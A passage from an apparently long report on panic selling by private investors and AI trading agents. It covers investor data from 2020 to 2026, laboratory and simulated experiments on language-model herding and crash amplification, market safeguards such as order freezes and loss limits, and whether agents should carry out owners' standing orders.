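The sale pays off only if the investor buys back at a lower price. By 16 April the index had already risen above the level at which they sold, although it was still 17% below its peak. An investor who waited until the end of May to buy back would own 10% fewer shares than one who never sold, and would still own 10% fewer at retirement. If the fund's price doubled by then, the $9,000 gap would grow to $18,000.

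The owner's 5% rule in the opening case has the same weakness, because it sets a condition for selling but none for buying back.

### What private investors did in 2020

Only about 8% of Vanguard's American households traded between 19 February and 20 March 2020, and seven in ten of those moved money into shares (ThinkAdvisor, *More Individual Investors Jumping Into Stock Market*, 2020). Older and wealthier clients were more likely to sell. Half of the households that traded made only one transaction (VISTA Today, *Vanguard Investors Remain Disciplined Despite Market Volatility*, 2020). Baxter-Derrington's *UK retail investors unmoved by market volatility* reports that 11% of British investors in a Vanguard-commissioned survey had sold something between March and May, and 45% had made no changes.

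Very few people sold everything. Vanguard found that less than 0.5% of its self-directed investors moved entirely into cash and were still there on 31 May. It compared each investor's result with what they would have had if they had left their portfolio alone:

| Date of comparison | Households with ordinary accounts that were better off for selling | Workplace pension savers who were better off for selling |
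|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 58% | 56% |
| 30 April | 32% | 31% |
| 31 May | 14% | 16% |

Most of these sales would have seemed sensible at the end of March and mistaken two months later, although the sellers had done nothing in between. This illustrates why trust law has a rule against judging decisions in hindsight.

The study probably exaggerates the cost of selling. It includes only people still in cash on 31 May, so it omits anyone who sold in early March and bought back near the low. Financial Advisor's *The Price of Panic* points out that some of Vanguard's "panickers" may have been trying to time the market. Vanguard also has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion, because it sells funds to people who buy and hold.

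For *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2020) surveyed Vanguard clients in February, March and April 2020. For clients who had responded in February, they also matched survey answers with trades. Between the February and March surveys, clients' average expected return over the next year fell from about 6% to just over 1%. Their average estimate of the chance that the market would fall by more than 30% within a year rose from 4.5% to about 8%. But the annual return they expected over ten years rose slightly, from 6.9% to 7.2%.

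About 70% of these clients left their portfolios essentially unchanged. Those who had been most optimistic in February sold the most, but they reduced the share of their portfolios in equities by only about one percentage point on average. By the end of March, the members of this group who traded had bought back some of the equities they had sold.

### April 2025 and November 2026

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners, and the S&P 500 fell by about 12% in four trading days. Accounts of what private investors did that month differ so much that they hardly seem to describe the same event:

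| Source of the data | What private investors did | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Bought a record $40 billion in April, including $4.7 billion on 4 April | Dollars |
| S&P Global | Sold a net $7.48 billion in the first week, then bought $7.32 billion over three weeks | Dollars, with index and exchange-traded funds counted separately |
| Vanguard | Buyers outnumbered sellers by nearly five to one from 3 to 9 April | Self-directed clients who traded |

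Axios' *Retail traders cash in on market rally* (2025) gives the JPMorgan figures and presents private investors as shrewd bargain hunters. An analyst quoted in S&P Global's *US retail equity investors bounce from heavy selling to buying in April* (2025) thought the early selling looked more like panic. The Vanguard figures come from de Visé's USA TODAY article *Tariffs tanked the stock market. Did investors panic and sell?* (2025). It adds that only 8.4% of Vanguard's self-directed clients traded at all, and that customers of Charles Schwab, another large broker, bought more than they sold.

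Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the sources treat funds. If a private investor sells Ford shares and puts the money into an exchange-traded fund, S&P Global's method seems to record a sale by a private investor and a purchase by a fund. That would help explain why its data show private investors selling $168 billion of shares in the year to April 2025. The market rose by more than 10% in that year, so panic is unlikely to explain all of the selling.

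Counting people also gives a different answer from counting dollars. Suppose five clients buy $2,000 of shares each and a sixth sells $50,000. Buyers outnumber sellers by five to one, but together the six have taken a net $40,000 out of the market. This could easily happen in a real crash, because the people who sell tend to be older and wealthier.

Estimates of panic selling also depend on which firm's customers are studied. Vanguard attracts people who buy funds and leave them alone, while many Robinhood customers trade individual shares. On 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% amid worries about spending on AI. Kawa (2026), in *I told you so*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs and the research firm Vanda both identified private investors as massive sellers that day, but that Robinhood's customers bought slightly more individual shares than they sold. Kawa has access to unusually detailed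 data because Robinhood owns Sherwood News, the publication Kawa writes for. However, Robinhood also has an interest in how its customers appear.

The amount of panic selling measured can depend on the time of day. International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026) cites Vanda data showing that private investors had sold a net $338 million of individual shares with less than an hour of trading left on 5 November. They then bought more than $100 million in the last ten minutes, and net sales for the day fell to $151 million. Net sales on 17 March 2020 were $502 million.

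Two weeks later the S&P 500 had a worse week, falling 8.6%. On Thursday 19 November Robinhood's customers had their second-largest day of net buying ever. The next day they had their largest day of net selling in 2026 (Kawa, 2026, *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*). They were buying again on Monday and Tuesday (Kawa, 2026, *Humanity's biggest win of the AI boom*). A researcher who looked only at Friday would have wrongly concluded that they had given up on the market.

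None of these totals measures panic selling directly. If three households in a thousand sell everything while fifty buy a little, the total may show net buying, with no sign of the three panic sellers. The totals also provide little information about AI agents, because Kawa's figures do not separate orders placed by agents from those placed by customers, and the agents' accounts are still small.

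### Do advised and automated accounts sell less?

Advisers or automatic systems might prevent panic selling, but a simple comparison of accounts cannot show whether they do. Vanguard excluded clients of its advice and managed-account services from its study of people who moved to cash. A writer in Financial Advisor, discussing the same crash, had not yet seen a study of how clients of professional planners fared.

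The number of trades is a misleading measure of panic selling, because advisers trade to keep a portfolio on plan. Vanguard says that most of its clients who trade either have a professional adviser or trade in a way consistent with restoring a planned mix of investments, as a robo-adviser does. An advised account may therefore have more trades than a self-directed one but less panic selling.

Most savers in workplace pensions pay in automatically from each month's salary. Vanguard found that 5% of self-directed savers in these plans traded between 19 February and 31 May 2020, compared with 17% of households with ordinary accounts. Fewer than 0.5% of each group moved entirely into cash. Automatic saving was associated with less trading, but these figures are too coarse to show whether savers in these plans panicked less.

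Selection also biases any such comparison, because people choose what kind of account to have. Suppose 0.2% of calm investors and 5% of anxious ones would sell out in a crash. If all the calm investors sign up for an automated service and none of the anxious ones do, its customers will sell out at one twenty-fifth of the rate of everyone else, even if the service has no effect. Conversely, if anxious people hire advisers because they don't trust themselves, advised clients could sell more than average even if the advice helps every one of them.

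A rule-based robo-adviser will not sell everything in a crash, so a client who panics has to choose a more cautious mix of investments or withdraw the money. If the company counts only the accounts that remain, its record will look excellent because it leaves out the clients who panicked and withdrew.

The same problems will affect any claim that AI agents reduce panic selling. The early users of Robinhood's agents chose to let software trade for them, so they may differ from other customers in age, wealth and appetite for risk. A fair test would offer agents to a random half of a group of willing customers, then compare the two halves, including anyone who switched the agent off or withdrew their money. The test would also have to run through a crash and involve many thousands of people, because so few investors sell out even in a crash.

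### Telling panic from a sale with a good reason

The size and speed of a sale are not enough to show why someone sold. Someone who sells everything on the worst day of a crash may be frightened, or may have just lost a job. An agent often has more information than the researchers did, because it has the owner's instructions and messages as well as the trades.

A need for cash is usually the easiest reason to recognise. The amount tends to match a particular expense, and the money soon leaves the account. If the owner needs $12,000 for a new roof, selling $12,000 of shares makes sense even at a bad price. Selling all $93,000 and leaving the proceeds in the account looks more like fear. An agent that can read the owner's other balances might also notice that the owner already has enough cash for the roof. But the agent will often know nothing about accounts at other firms or a partner's income.

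Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have good reason to sell quickly, or may be forced to. Suppose an owner holds $100,000 of shares, half of them bought with a loan from the broker. A 7% fall in the shares wipes out 14% of the owner's own money, and if prices keep falling the broker can demand repayment or sell the shares itself. Selling some shares early may prevent a larger forced sale later. Professional investors also sell to reduce their borrowing. On 5 November 2026, one measure of borrowing by American hedge funds had its fifth-largest daily drop since 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Retail Investors Net Bought $1.86 Billion in Nvidia Over Five Sessions* (2026). The agent can see any such loan in the account. In the opening case the owner has banned borrowing, so a loan cannot be the reason to sell.

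A change of outlook is harder to assess. In March 2020, Vanguard's clients had become much more pessimistic about the next year but not about the next ten. An owner who needs the money in a year could reasonably sell for that reason, but a bad year matters much less to one who will retire in twenty years. The agent can therefore compare the period the owner is worried about with when they will need the money.

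Sometimes investors' long-term outlook changes as well. *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from 8 April 2025, six days after the tariff announcement. The average expected return over one year was below zero for the first time since the survey began in 2017, and the average estimate of the chance of a crash had doubled to 12%. This time the expected return over ten years fell too. The paper suggests that investors may have seen the pandemic as temporary and the tariffs as a lasting drag on the economy. An owner who sold for that reason may have been wrong, but was not necessarily panicking.

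However, gloomy remarks are not a request to sell. Giglio and colleagues found that investors who expect a return one percentage point lower over the next year hold only about 0.7 points less of their portfolio in shares. A standard economic model would predict a difference of more than four points. Using the 0.7-point estimate, an owner whose forecast drops by five points would want to hold about 3.5 points less in shares, or roughly $3,500 in a $100,000 account. An agent that sold half the portfolio after reading a few worried messages would be reacting far more strongly than most people do.

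Some owners discover in their first crash that they cannot bear a loss they had thought they could accept. They may be right to hold fewer shares from then on, even if the middle of a crash is a poor time to make the change. One useful sign of whether an owner has reconsidered the plan or is panicking is what they intend to do next. An owner who wants to move permanently from 100% in shares to 60% has revised the plan, but one who wants to sell everything and buy back "when things calm down" has probably not considered that the shares may by then cost more than they sold for.

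None of these signs is conclusive, and two identical orders may have opposite motives. The motive is clearer in the opening case, because the owner wrote the 5% rule long before the fall. The rule may be unwise, and the owner may have written it because an earlier crash frightened them, but the sale at noon would not be a panicked reaction to this one.

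## Whether models trained on human writing panic and herd

A language model trained on human writing might have picked up the human habit of selling in a crash, even though an AI agent has no savings of its own to lose. In experiments, some models sell when prices fall and others hold or buy, but most sell in response to an alarming headline that nobody has confirmed. In simulated markets, the greater danger is that hundreds of agents make the same decision within a few minutes, which can deepen a crash even when each decision looks reasonable by itself.

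### The argument from training data

The case for expecting panic from a language model has four premises:

1. Human writing records a great deal of panic selling and herding.
2. A language model learns the patterns in that writing.
3. Those patterns survive the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant.
4. They affect the orders the model places when it trades.

Human writing contains a lot of panic, and probably exaggerates how common it is. In October 2008, only about three in a thousand households at one large broker sold out, but the rest were less newsworthy. Human writing also contains a lot of advice against panicking. Newspaper columns tell readers to stay calm in every crash, and textbooks present panic selling as a mistake. A model that imitated all this could as easily resemble a cautious adviser as a frightened seller. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language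 Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, suggest that this is why the four models they tested were less biased than people on most measures. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing a model's training data.

Models do learn about particular crashes, but they may not learn general lessons from them. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small Google model, on the tweet. The model sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When Barack Obama's name was replaced with "the President", it sold in 96%. The model had apparently memorised the episode without learning to treat similar reports with caution.

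Later training can greatly change how a model trades. In an experimental market in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B pushed a share's price far from its true value, while copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size, priced it almost perfectly. Training can also add herding. In *InvestAlign*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked 119 people how much they would put into shares after an investment assistant had made its own choice. Four small models answered noticeably differently from the people, but further training on examples from a mathematical theory of herding brought models' answers closer to the people's. A company could similarly produce a herding agent by accident, for instance by training it on records of what its customers did in past crashes.

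The third premise is unreliable because a model's habits depend on its training, which differs between companies and model versions. Testing the fourth requires trading experiments that can distinguish several kinds of behaviour that look alike from outside.

### Herding, correlated response and extrapolation

Suppose thousands of agents sell the fund in the opening case as soon as trading resumes at a quarter past twelve. They could have done so for any of these reasons:

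- **Herding:** each agent sells because it sees others selling, even if its own information gives it no reason to.
- **Correlated response:** the agents share a model or read the same headline, and reach the same decision without watching one another.
- **Extrapolation:** each agent expects the morning's fall to continue.

Herding and correlated responses to the same news would produce identical orders, but they need different remedies. Hiding other traders' orders would prevent herding, but it would not stop models from reacting alike to the same headline. Using a mixture of models might reduce correlated responses. But according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), it would not prevent herding, because different models can still follow one another if they trade in the same environment. A mixture may also provide less variety than it seems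 to. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Researchers have also tested models for the disposition effect, which is people's tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. If an owner bought the fund last month at $100 and it is now at $93, this tendency would favour holding, which is nearly the opposite of panic selling. An owner who bought years ago at $60 still has a large gain, so it would favour selling. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) found that some models sold gains more readily than losses and also took account of a share's past high. Measured from a recent high of $100, the owner who bought at $60 has a loss, so the direction of the bias depends on which earlier price the model compares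 with today's.

### Tests of herding

In a typical herding experiment, each trader receives a private clue about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding. If many traders do this, they start a cascade, in which trades no longer reveal the traders' private clues.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their private clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, according to the summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Cascades accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

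However, the researchers could induce the models to herd when herding was the best strategy. Copying others is sometimes sensible, for example if ten well-informed traders have already sold. But it can still harm everyone else, because sensible copying can make a market fall just as far as fearful copying. In other versions of the experiment, the models showed some human biases.

Yee and Koh found a smaller gap between models and people. Models told to act as analytical investors herded 61% of the time, compared with about 70% for people. When the prompt instead described an investor who valued collective wisdom, the rate rose to 90%. Loss aversion also changed with the prompt. The analytical investors would accept a coin toss that might lose them $100 if they stood to win about $112, while people typically want about $225. Models told to find losses especially painful wanted $300. An owner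 who writes "I hate losing money, and pay attention to what other investors are doing" could therefore get an agent that is much more prone to herding and avoiding losses than if they had mentioned neither.

An agent can sell near the bottom of a crash without feeling fear, if it forecasts that the fall will continue and acts on that forecast. Yee and Koh nevertheless consider panic selling outside the scope of their method, because models do not experience fear.

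### Forecasts and bubbles in laboratory markets

Ouyang and Sui tested how models make such forecasts in a market where every trader was an AI agent. Each agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash, and traded for twenty rounds after three practice rounds. Cash earned 5% interest per round. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, averaging 0.7, and the experimenters bought back all the shares at 14 after the last round. A share was therefore worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout, and the experimenters told the agents this in the prompt.

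In each round, the agents wrote down their plans, forecast future prices and submitted orders. All trades then took place at the single price at which the most shares could change hands. Most comparisons between models come from markets with 20 copies of a single model. The average price across fourteen models rose above 14 and then fell, as prices often do when people take part in this experiment.

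The agents extrapolated from recent returns. After a 10% rise in the latest round, their forecasts for the return over the next ten rounds were about four percentage points higher. The same estimate implies lower forecasts after a fall, although these markets had no sudden crash to test that. Agents that expected higher returns were also more likely to buy. Ouyang and Sui believe that agents act on their forecasts more readily than people, whose portfolios change little when their expectations change. The comparison is loose, because Ouyang and Sui recorded whether an agent was a net buyer, while the surveys of Vanguard clients measured the proportion of a portfolio in shares. If they are right, agents lack the inertia that stops most people from selling when they become pessimistic.

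The agents also showed a disposition effect. Those with a gain were about four percentage points more likely to be net sellers than those without one. Yee and Koh found almost no such effect compared with the human benchmark. Both results could be correct, because Ouyang and Sui had about 65,000 observations, enough to detect a tendency too weak to matter much in any single decision.

The agents showed little sign of herding. Ouyang and Sui had another model score the agents' written plans and reflections from 0 to 1 for various kinds of reasoning. Momentum-chasing, or buying because the price has been rising, scored about 0.18 higher in rounds when the share was overpriced. Herding scored at most 0.014 higher. Many agents recognised that the price was too high and planned to sell before it fell.

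Finally, Ouyang and Sui added instructions to every agent's prompt and compared what appear to be average prices. The figure was 17.0 without extra instructions, 22.3 when they told agents to chase trends, and 15.4 when they told them to concentrate on the share's value. Instructions to herd, or not to, made no significant difference. Making the agents more loss-averse lowered the figure to 14.1, almost exactly what the share was worth. Prompts can change how agents trade, but this experiment cannot show whether a calming sentence would stop an agent from selling in a crash.

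*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) had already tested nearly the same market, running three markets for each of six models and nineteen with human participants. The table gives the typical gap between the market price and the true value of 14 (the square root of the average squared gap).

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
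| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Not tested | Less than 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Not tested | 10.7 |
| People | 20.7 | Not tested |

Even the worst model was closer to the true value than the people were. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o seemed to trade calmly in one study and were prone to mispricing in the other, even though both studies used the same dividends, interest rate and number of traders. The prompts differed, and Henning and colleagues ran thirty rounds instead of twenty. If such modest changes can alter the results this much, neither study is a good guide to what the same model would do in a brokerage account.

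Some models in Henning and colleagues' study behaved less sensibly. Copies of Grok-2 produced a bubble followed by a crash, and copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro traded shares well below 14 for a time, even though any price under 14 was a bargain. The models' strategies also varied less than people's, which makes correlated responses more likely. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market of AI agents will form a bubble.

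### How three recent models reacted to falling prices and bad news

Wang and Saxena's experiment comes closer to a fast crash, because it shows models how a share price has changed over the past five minutes. They tested small, fast versions of three recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model made 324 decisions, three in each of 108 situations. In every situation it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon and had to buy, sell or hold. The five-minute price change ranged from −6% to +6%, and the model had either just bought the shares or was already 3% below its purchase price. Half of the situations also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

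Without the report, the models behaved very differently:

- Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was already losing money.
- Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares, but sold in up to a third of cases if it had a loss.

DeepSeek's behaviour is the closest to panic selling in these experiments, and it is the reverse of a disposition effect. The 89% figure comes from only nine answers, eight of which were sales.

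With the report, the differences almost vanished. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. They nearly always sold the whole position. Wang and Saxena also tested two of the models with a report that the company had cut its profit forecast or that its chief executive had resigned, and the effect was similar. Selling might be right if the news is true, but the models had only one unconfirmed report. Luna was more careful with the White House tweet and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It held in 318 of 324 of those decisions, usually noting that the item needed confirmation. But it sold every time on a fake press release modelled on one that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

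The basic prompt did not describe an owner or a goal, so Wang and Saxena also tried adding a sentence about the investor, such as a buy-and-hold saver, a conservative retiree or a momentum trader. Across the five descriptions, DeepSeek sold on the report 67% of the time, down from 100%, and Luna 53%, down from 77%. The rates fell because the models held when the investor was a buy-and-hold saver or looked for undervalued shares. But Luna, which had never sold on price alone, began to do so when trading for a momentum investor. This suggests that for an agent managing a real account, the owner's stated goals may matter as much as the choice of model.

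### How 400 agents deepened a crash

To test how these decisions would affect a market, Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a share worth $100. Some simulated traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. The rest of the market became less liquid as prices grew more volatile. Each AI agent managed 300 shares for one private investor and made a decision every four minutes, with the agents acting at staggered times. Wang and Saxena chose four minutes because a popular open-source trading agent took that long to reach a decision. The simulated agents bought and sold at the rates the real models had shown in the tests.

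In one simulated crash, a large outside seller dumped 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without any agents, the price fell 9.2% and recovered within minutes, much as American shares did in the flash crash of 2010. With 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, it fell 17.3%. As the price dropped, the agents' positions went into loss and they began to sell, which lowered the price for the agents whose turn came next. By the end of the hour, their owners were 6.9% worse off than if the agents had held their shares, or about $2,070 on a $30,000 position. With 400 Gemini agents, the price fell only 10.8%, because they bought some of the cheap shares. Luna agents made no difference to the fall.

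In another version, the only shock was the unconfirmed report. It barely moved a market without agents, but with 300 or more agents the price fell at least 5% in every run, whichever model they used. The agents' timing explains much of the fall. Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares between them, and when a single seller sold that many over ten minutes, the price fell 2.6%. When the agents sold after the report, they did so within about four minutes, and the price fell by more than 9%.

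In this version, the agents read the same report and drew the same conclusion without copying one another, so it is a case of correlated response. The outside crash is closer to extrapolation, since DeepSeek sold because the price had been falling. Neither depended on the models being slow. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%. More variety made the outside crash smaller but did not prevent it. The drop was 12.8% with a mixture of the three models and 13.3% when each agent ran on its own schedule.

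There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to real markets. The models were small, and Robinhood offered none of them in its app demonstration. The simulated share was so thinly traded that selling about $12 million of it lowered the price by 2.6%. The roughly $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts is little compared with the daily trading in a large S&P 500 fund, but it could be a lot for a small company's shares. In a simulated market ten times deeper, 3,000 agents were enough to cause a crash in nearly every run, but to do the same in a real market they would all have to own the same share.

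### What stopped the crashes

Wang and Saxena tried several protections against the agents' selling. The table shows the average largest fall, in per cent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Protection | Unconfirmed report | Sale of 120,000 shares | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents with no protection | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
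| Loss limit that halts the agent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second source needed before acting on news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange's five-minute pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

The freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A simple rule triggered it, without waiting for a model to decide. The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. The limit worked well in the outside crash because it halted agents before they could add to the selling, but it was less effective after the report because many agents sold before they had lost anything.

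Requiring a second source completely solved the problem of the false report, but it could not help when agents were reacting to prices. It is also less dependable than it appears in the table, since a second news outlet may repeat the first. When this check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

The exchange's trading pause follows the limit up/limit down rules for individual shares. It never started in the runs with the unconfirmed report, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the price band moved down with the five-minute average price. The pause did start in the outside crash, and it helped somewhat.

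When each agent had a stop-loss that automatically sold its position after a 3% loss, instead of halting the agent, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and their sales pushed still more. These collapses didn't depend on errors by the models. The owner's 5% rule in the opening case works similarly, although it sells only half the shares, the agent checks it only once an hour, and the fund is far more liquid. Such a rule does no harm to the market when one owner uses it, but it could if thousands of owners used it for shares in the same small company.

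Wang and Saxena tested whether a freeze traps owners in a share that has really lost value. They simulated true bad news that cut the share's value from $100 to $92. Without protection, 400 agents drove the price to about $82 or $83, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled almost exactly at $92. The owners still lost 8%, but they avoided selling for less than the share was worth. This result depends on the price settling within an hour. In a decline like that of 2008, an owner who held through every freeze would have kept losing money for months.

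A freeze can also interrupt ordinary trading, because agents' own orders sometimes move the price enough to trigger it. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents set off 0.6 freezes on average and 400 Gemini agents set off 2.4. A less sensitive trigger reduced these to 0.2 and 1.5, and still gave good protection when combined with the loss limit. A needless ten-minute freeze hardly affects someone saving for retirement in twenty years, but it could matter more to an owner who has to raise cash that afternoon.

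### Regulators' warnings and the falls of November 2026

Before private investors had AI agents, regulators were already warning about the danger of AI systems trading alike. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes a Bank of England staff blog post arguing that if several firms traded with opaque models, neither the firms nor their supervisors could easily predict the effect on markets. Wang and Saxena report that by mid-2026 the Bank was publicly warning that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

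In a speech in late 2025, a Federal Reserve official said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability. The experiments support both claims. Models that rely on their own information may be less likely than people to inflate a bubble, but they may still sell together when they all receive the same bad news.

Records of what agents did during the sharp falls of November 2026 would be better evidence than any simulation. Kawa's figures for that month do not separate agents' orders from those of other customers. Robinhood should be able to separate them, because its agents trade in their own accounts.

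### Selling before the other agents

If other agents are about to sell, an owner might gain by selling first. An agent that sold for this reason would not be panicking, and might be right. The more people sell, the stronger the reason for others to sell, which economists call a complementarity. Researchers quoted by Axios say that such complementarities make markets prone to bank runs and fire sales, and they expect AI to make these complementarities stronger.

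Wang and Saxena's simulated prices allow a rough calculation of what the first seller gains, which they did not measure. Suppose an owner has 300 shares worth $100 each when an alarming report appears. The owner gets $99 a share by selling early. Selling late brings $91 a share if the report is false, or $83 if it is true and each share is now worth $92.

| What the owner does | Report is false, and the price returns to $100 | Report is true, and the price settles at $92 |
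|---|---|---|
| Sells early | $29,700 | $29,700 |
| Sells late | $27,300 | $24,900 |
| Holds | $30,000 | $27,600 |

Joining the selling once it is well under way is the worst choice whether the report is true or false. Selling early beats holding only if the report is true, although an early seller could also come out ahead after a false report if the agent recognised the low point in time and bought back near $91.

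A private owner's agent is unlikely to sell early in a crash. Wang and Saxena put the reaction time of high-frequency traders at less than a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with more than four minutes for the open-source agent they timed. The agent in the opening case checks the account once an hour, so by the time it notices a fall, it would usually be deciding whether to sell late or hold. Making all the agents faster would not help their owners, because the agents would still be competing with one another, and in the simulation faster agents made the crash much deeper.

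Some owners have to sell soon anyway, perhaps to pay for a house, and cannot wait for a recovery. If their agent delays, it may have to sell at a price that other agents have pushed down. An agent that knows about such a deadline therefore has a good reason to sell promptly, whatever it believes about the report.

### Whether an agent owes the market restraint

An agent held to a human manager's duty of loyalty should not sacrifice its owner's money for the sake of the market. Doing so would achieve very little anyway, because one agent's sale has a small effect on the price. Even in the thinly traded share Wang and Saxena studied, selling 300 shares in calm conditions lowered the price by about 12 cents.

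If every agent had held back at once in the outside crash, the owners of the 400 DeepSeek agents would have avoided an average loss of nearly 7%. Each owner would benefit from a rule that applied to everyone, but an owner who expected true bad news would prefer to be the only one exempt. An agent can't solve this by considering other owners, but the broker or the exchange can solve it by imposing the same freeze on all agents. A broker should explain the freeze when owners sign up.

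Existing rules for automated trading already do part of this. In the United States, an SEC rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. These rules deal mainly with malfunctions at a single firm, so they might not stop thousands of customers' agents from each placing a permitted order in the same four minutes. Many banks also seem poorly prepared to stop an AI system quickly. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either an emergency switch for their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

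Some forms of restraint do serve the owner. Checking an alarming report against a second source protects the owner from selling because of a hoax and keeps one more seller out of the market. Dividing a large sale into smaller orders can get the owner a better price when there are few buyers. In the simulation with 200 agents, the unconfirmed report caused a crash in about nine runs out of ten when each agent sold everything in one order, and in none when each divided its sale into four. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time even when they divided their sales.

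## Standing instructions: when carrying them out serves the owner

Standing instructions differ in how much they specify in advance. A goal, such as "retire in 2045", describes what the money is for but doesn't specify any trades. A limit, such as "never more than 60% in shares", rules out some portfolios. A conditional order, such as "sell if it falls 10%", specifies both a trade and the event that triggers it. The owner's 5% rule in the opening case is a conditional order, even though its purpose is to limit losses.

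Instructions that set a goal or a limit rarely require a sale in a crash. Suppose an owner caps shares at 60% of the portfolio and holds $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If shares fall 20%, they make up $48,000 of an $88,000 portfolio, or about 55%, which is below the cap. An agent that sold shares to respect the limit would have misread it. Most of the difficulty in a crash therefore comes from conditional orders.

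### Why the agent should usually carry them out

People write most conditional orders on calm days, partly because they expect to decide badly on turbulent ones. An owner who watches a loss grow may hold on, hoping to break even, then sell near the bottom and be too frightened to buy again. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, designed a model rule to counter both habits by fixing in advance the loss at which the investor sells and the gain at which the investor buys again.

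Owners also rely on their instructions when they make other choices. Someone who could not bear to lose more than about $10,000 might put $100,000 into shares only because a rule will sell some of them when prices start to fall. Without the rule, they might have invested $50,000. An agent that drops the rule during a crash leaves the owner with a portfolio they would not have chosen without it.

The need for predictability also supports the legal duty of obedience. If an agent reinterprets instructions under stress, two owners with identical rules could get different results on the same afternoon. In *Regulatory Notice 21-12*, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, says they may change how they handle orders in extreme markets only if they still treat customers' orders fairly, consistently and reasonably.

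The argument against carrying out a standing instruction literally is that the owner may not have foreseen the conditions in which it would apply. Even an owner who was calm when giving the instruction may have been careless, or may have since forgotten it. At the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016), Jeffrey Brown of the broker Charles Schwab said that customers enter stop orders and forget about them, and that a sudden price move then triggers the sale of their shares, sometimes after they have changed their minds.

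### How a stop order sells far below its level

Stop orders are a good test of literal execution, because brokers' systems carry them out without any judgement. Suppose an owner has 400 shares in a small fund priced at $50, with a stop order at $45. The owner expects to receive about $18,000 if the order ever sells. In a thin market, the sale could go like this:

1. The price drops and somebody trades at $45, which activates the stop order.
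2. The order is now a market order for 400 shares, which the broker must execute fully and promptly.
3. Most buyers have withdrawn. Those who remain want 100 shares at $44, 100 at $42 and 200 at $37, so the owner receives $16,000, an average of $40 a share.
4. The latest trade is now at $37. It activates other owners' stop orders between $37 and $45, and those orders meet even fewer buyers.

A stop-limit order avoids the worst of these prices. It also activates at $45, but then becomes a limit order. With a limit of $42, the owner sells 200 shares for $8,600 and the other 200 remain unsold. If the fund recovers to $42, the order sells them at that price unless someone cancels it first. If the fund keeps falling, they remain unsold.

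| Order on 400 shares | Owner's total if the fund recovers to $49 | Owner's total if the fund falls to $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at $45 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Stop at $45 with a limit of $42 | $17,000 | $14,600 |
| No order | $19,600 | $12,000 |

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-19* (2016) recommends limit orders to customers who care more about the price than about selling immediately. Brown pointed out that people use stop orders because they aren't watching the market. A customer whose stop-limit order fails to sell may therefore not find out until the price is much lower. An agent could notice the unsold shares and reconsider the limit, although one that checks once an hour might find out nearly as late as the owner.

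### What happened on 6 May 2010

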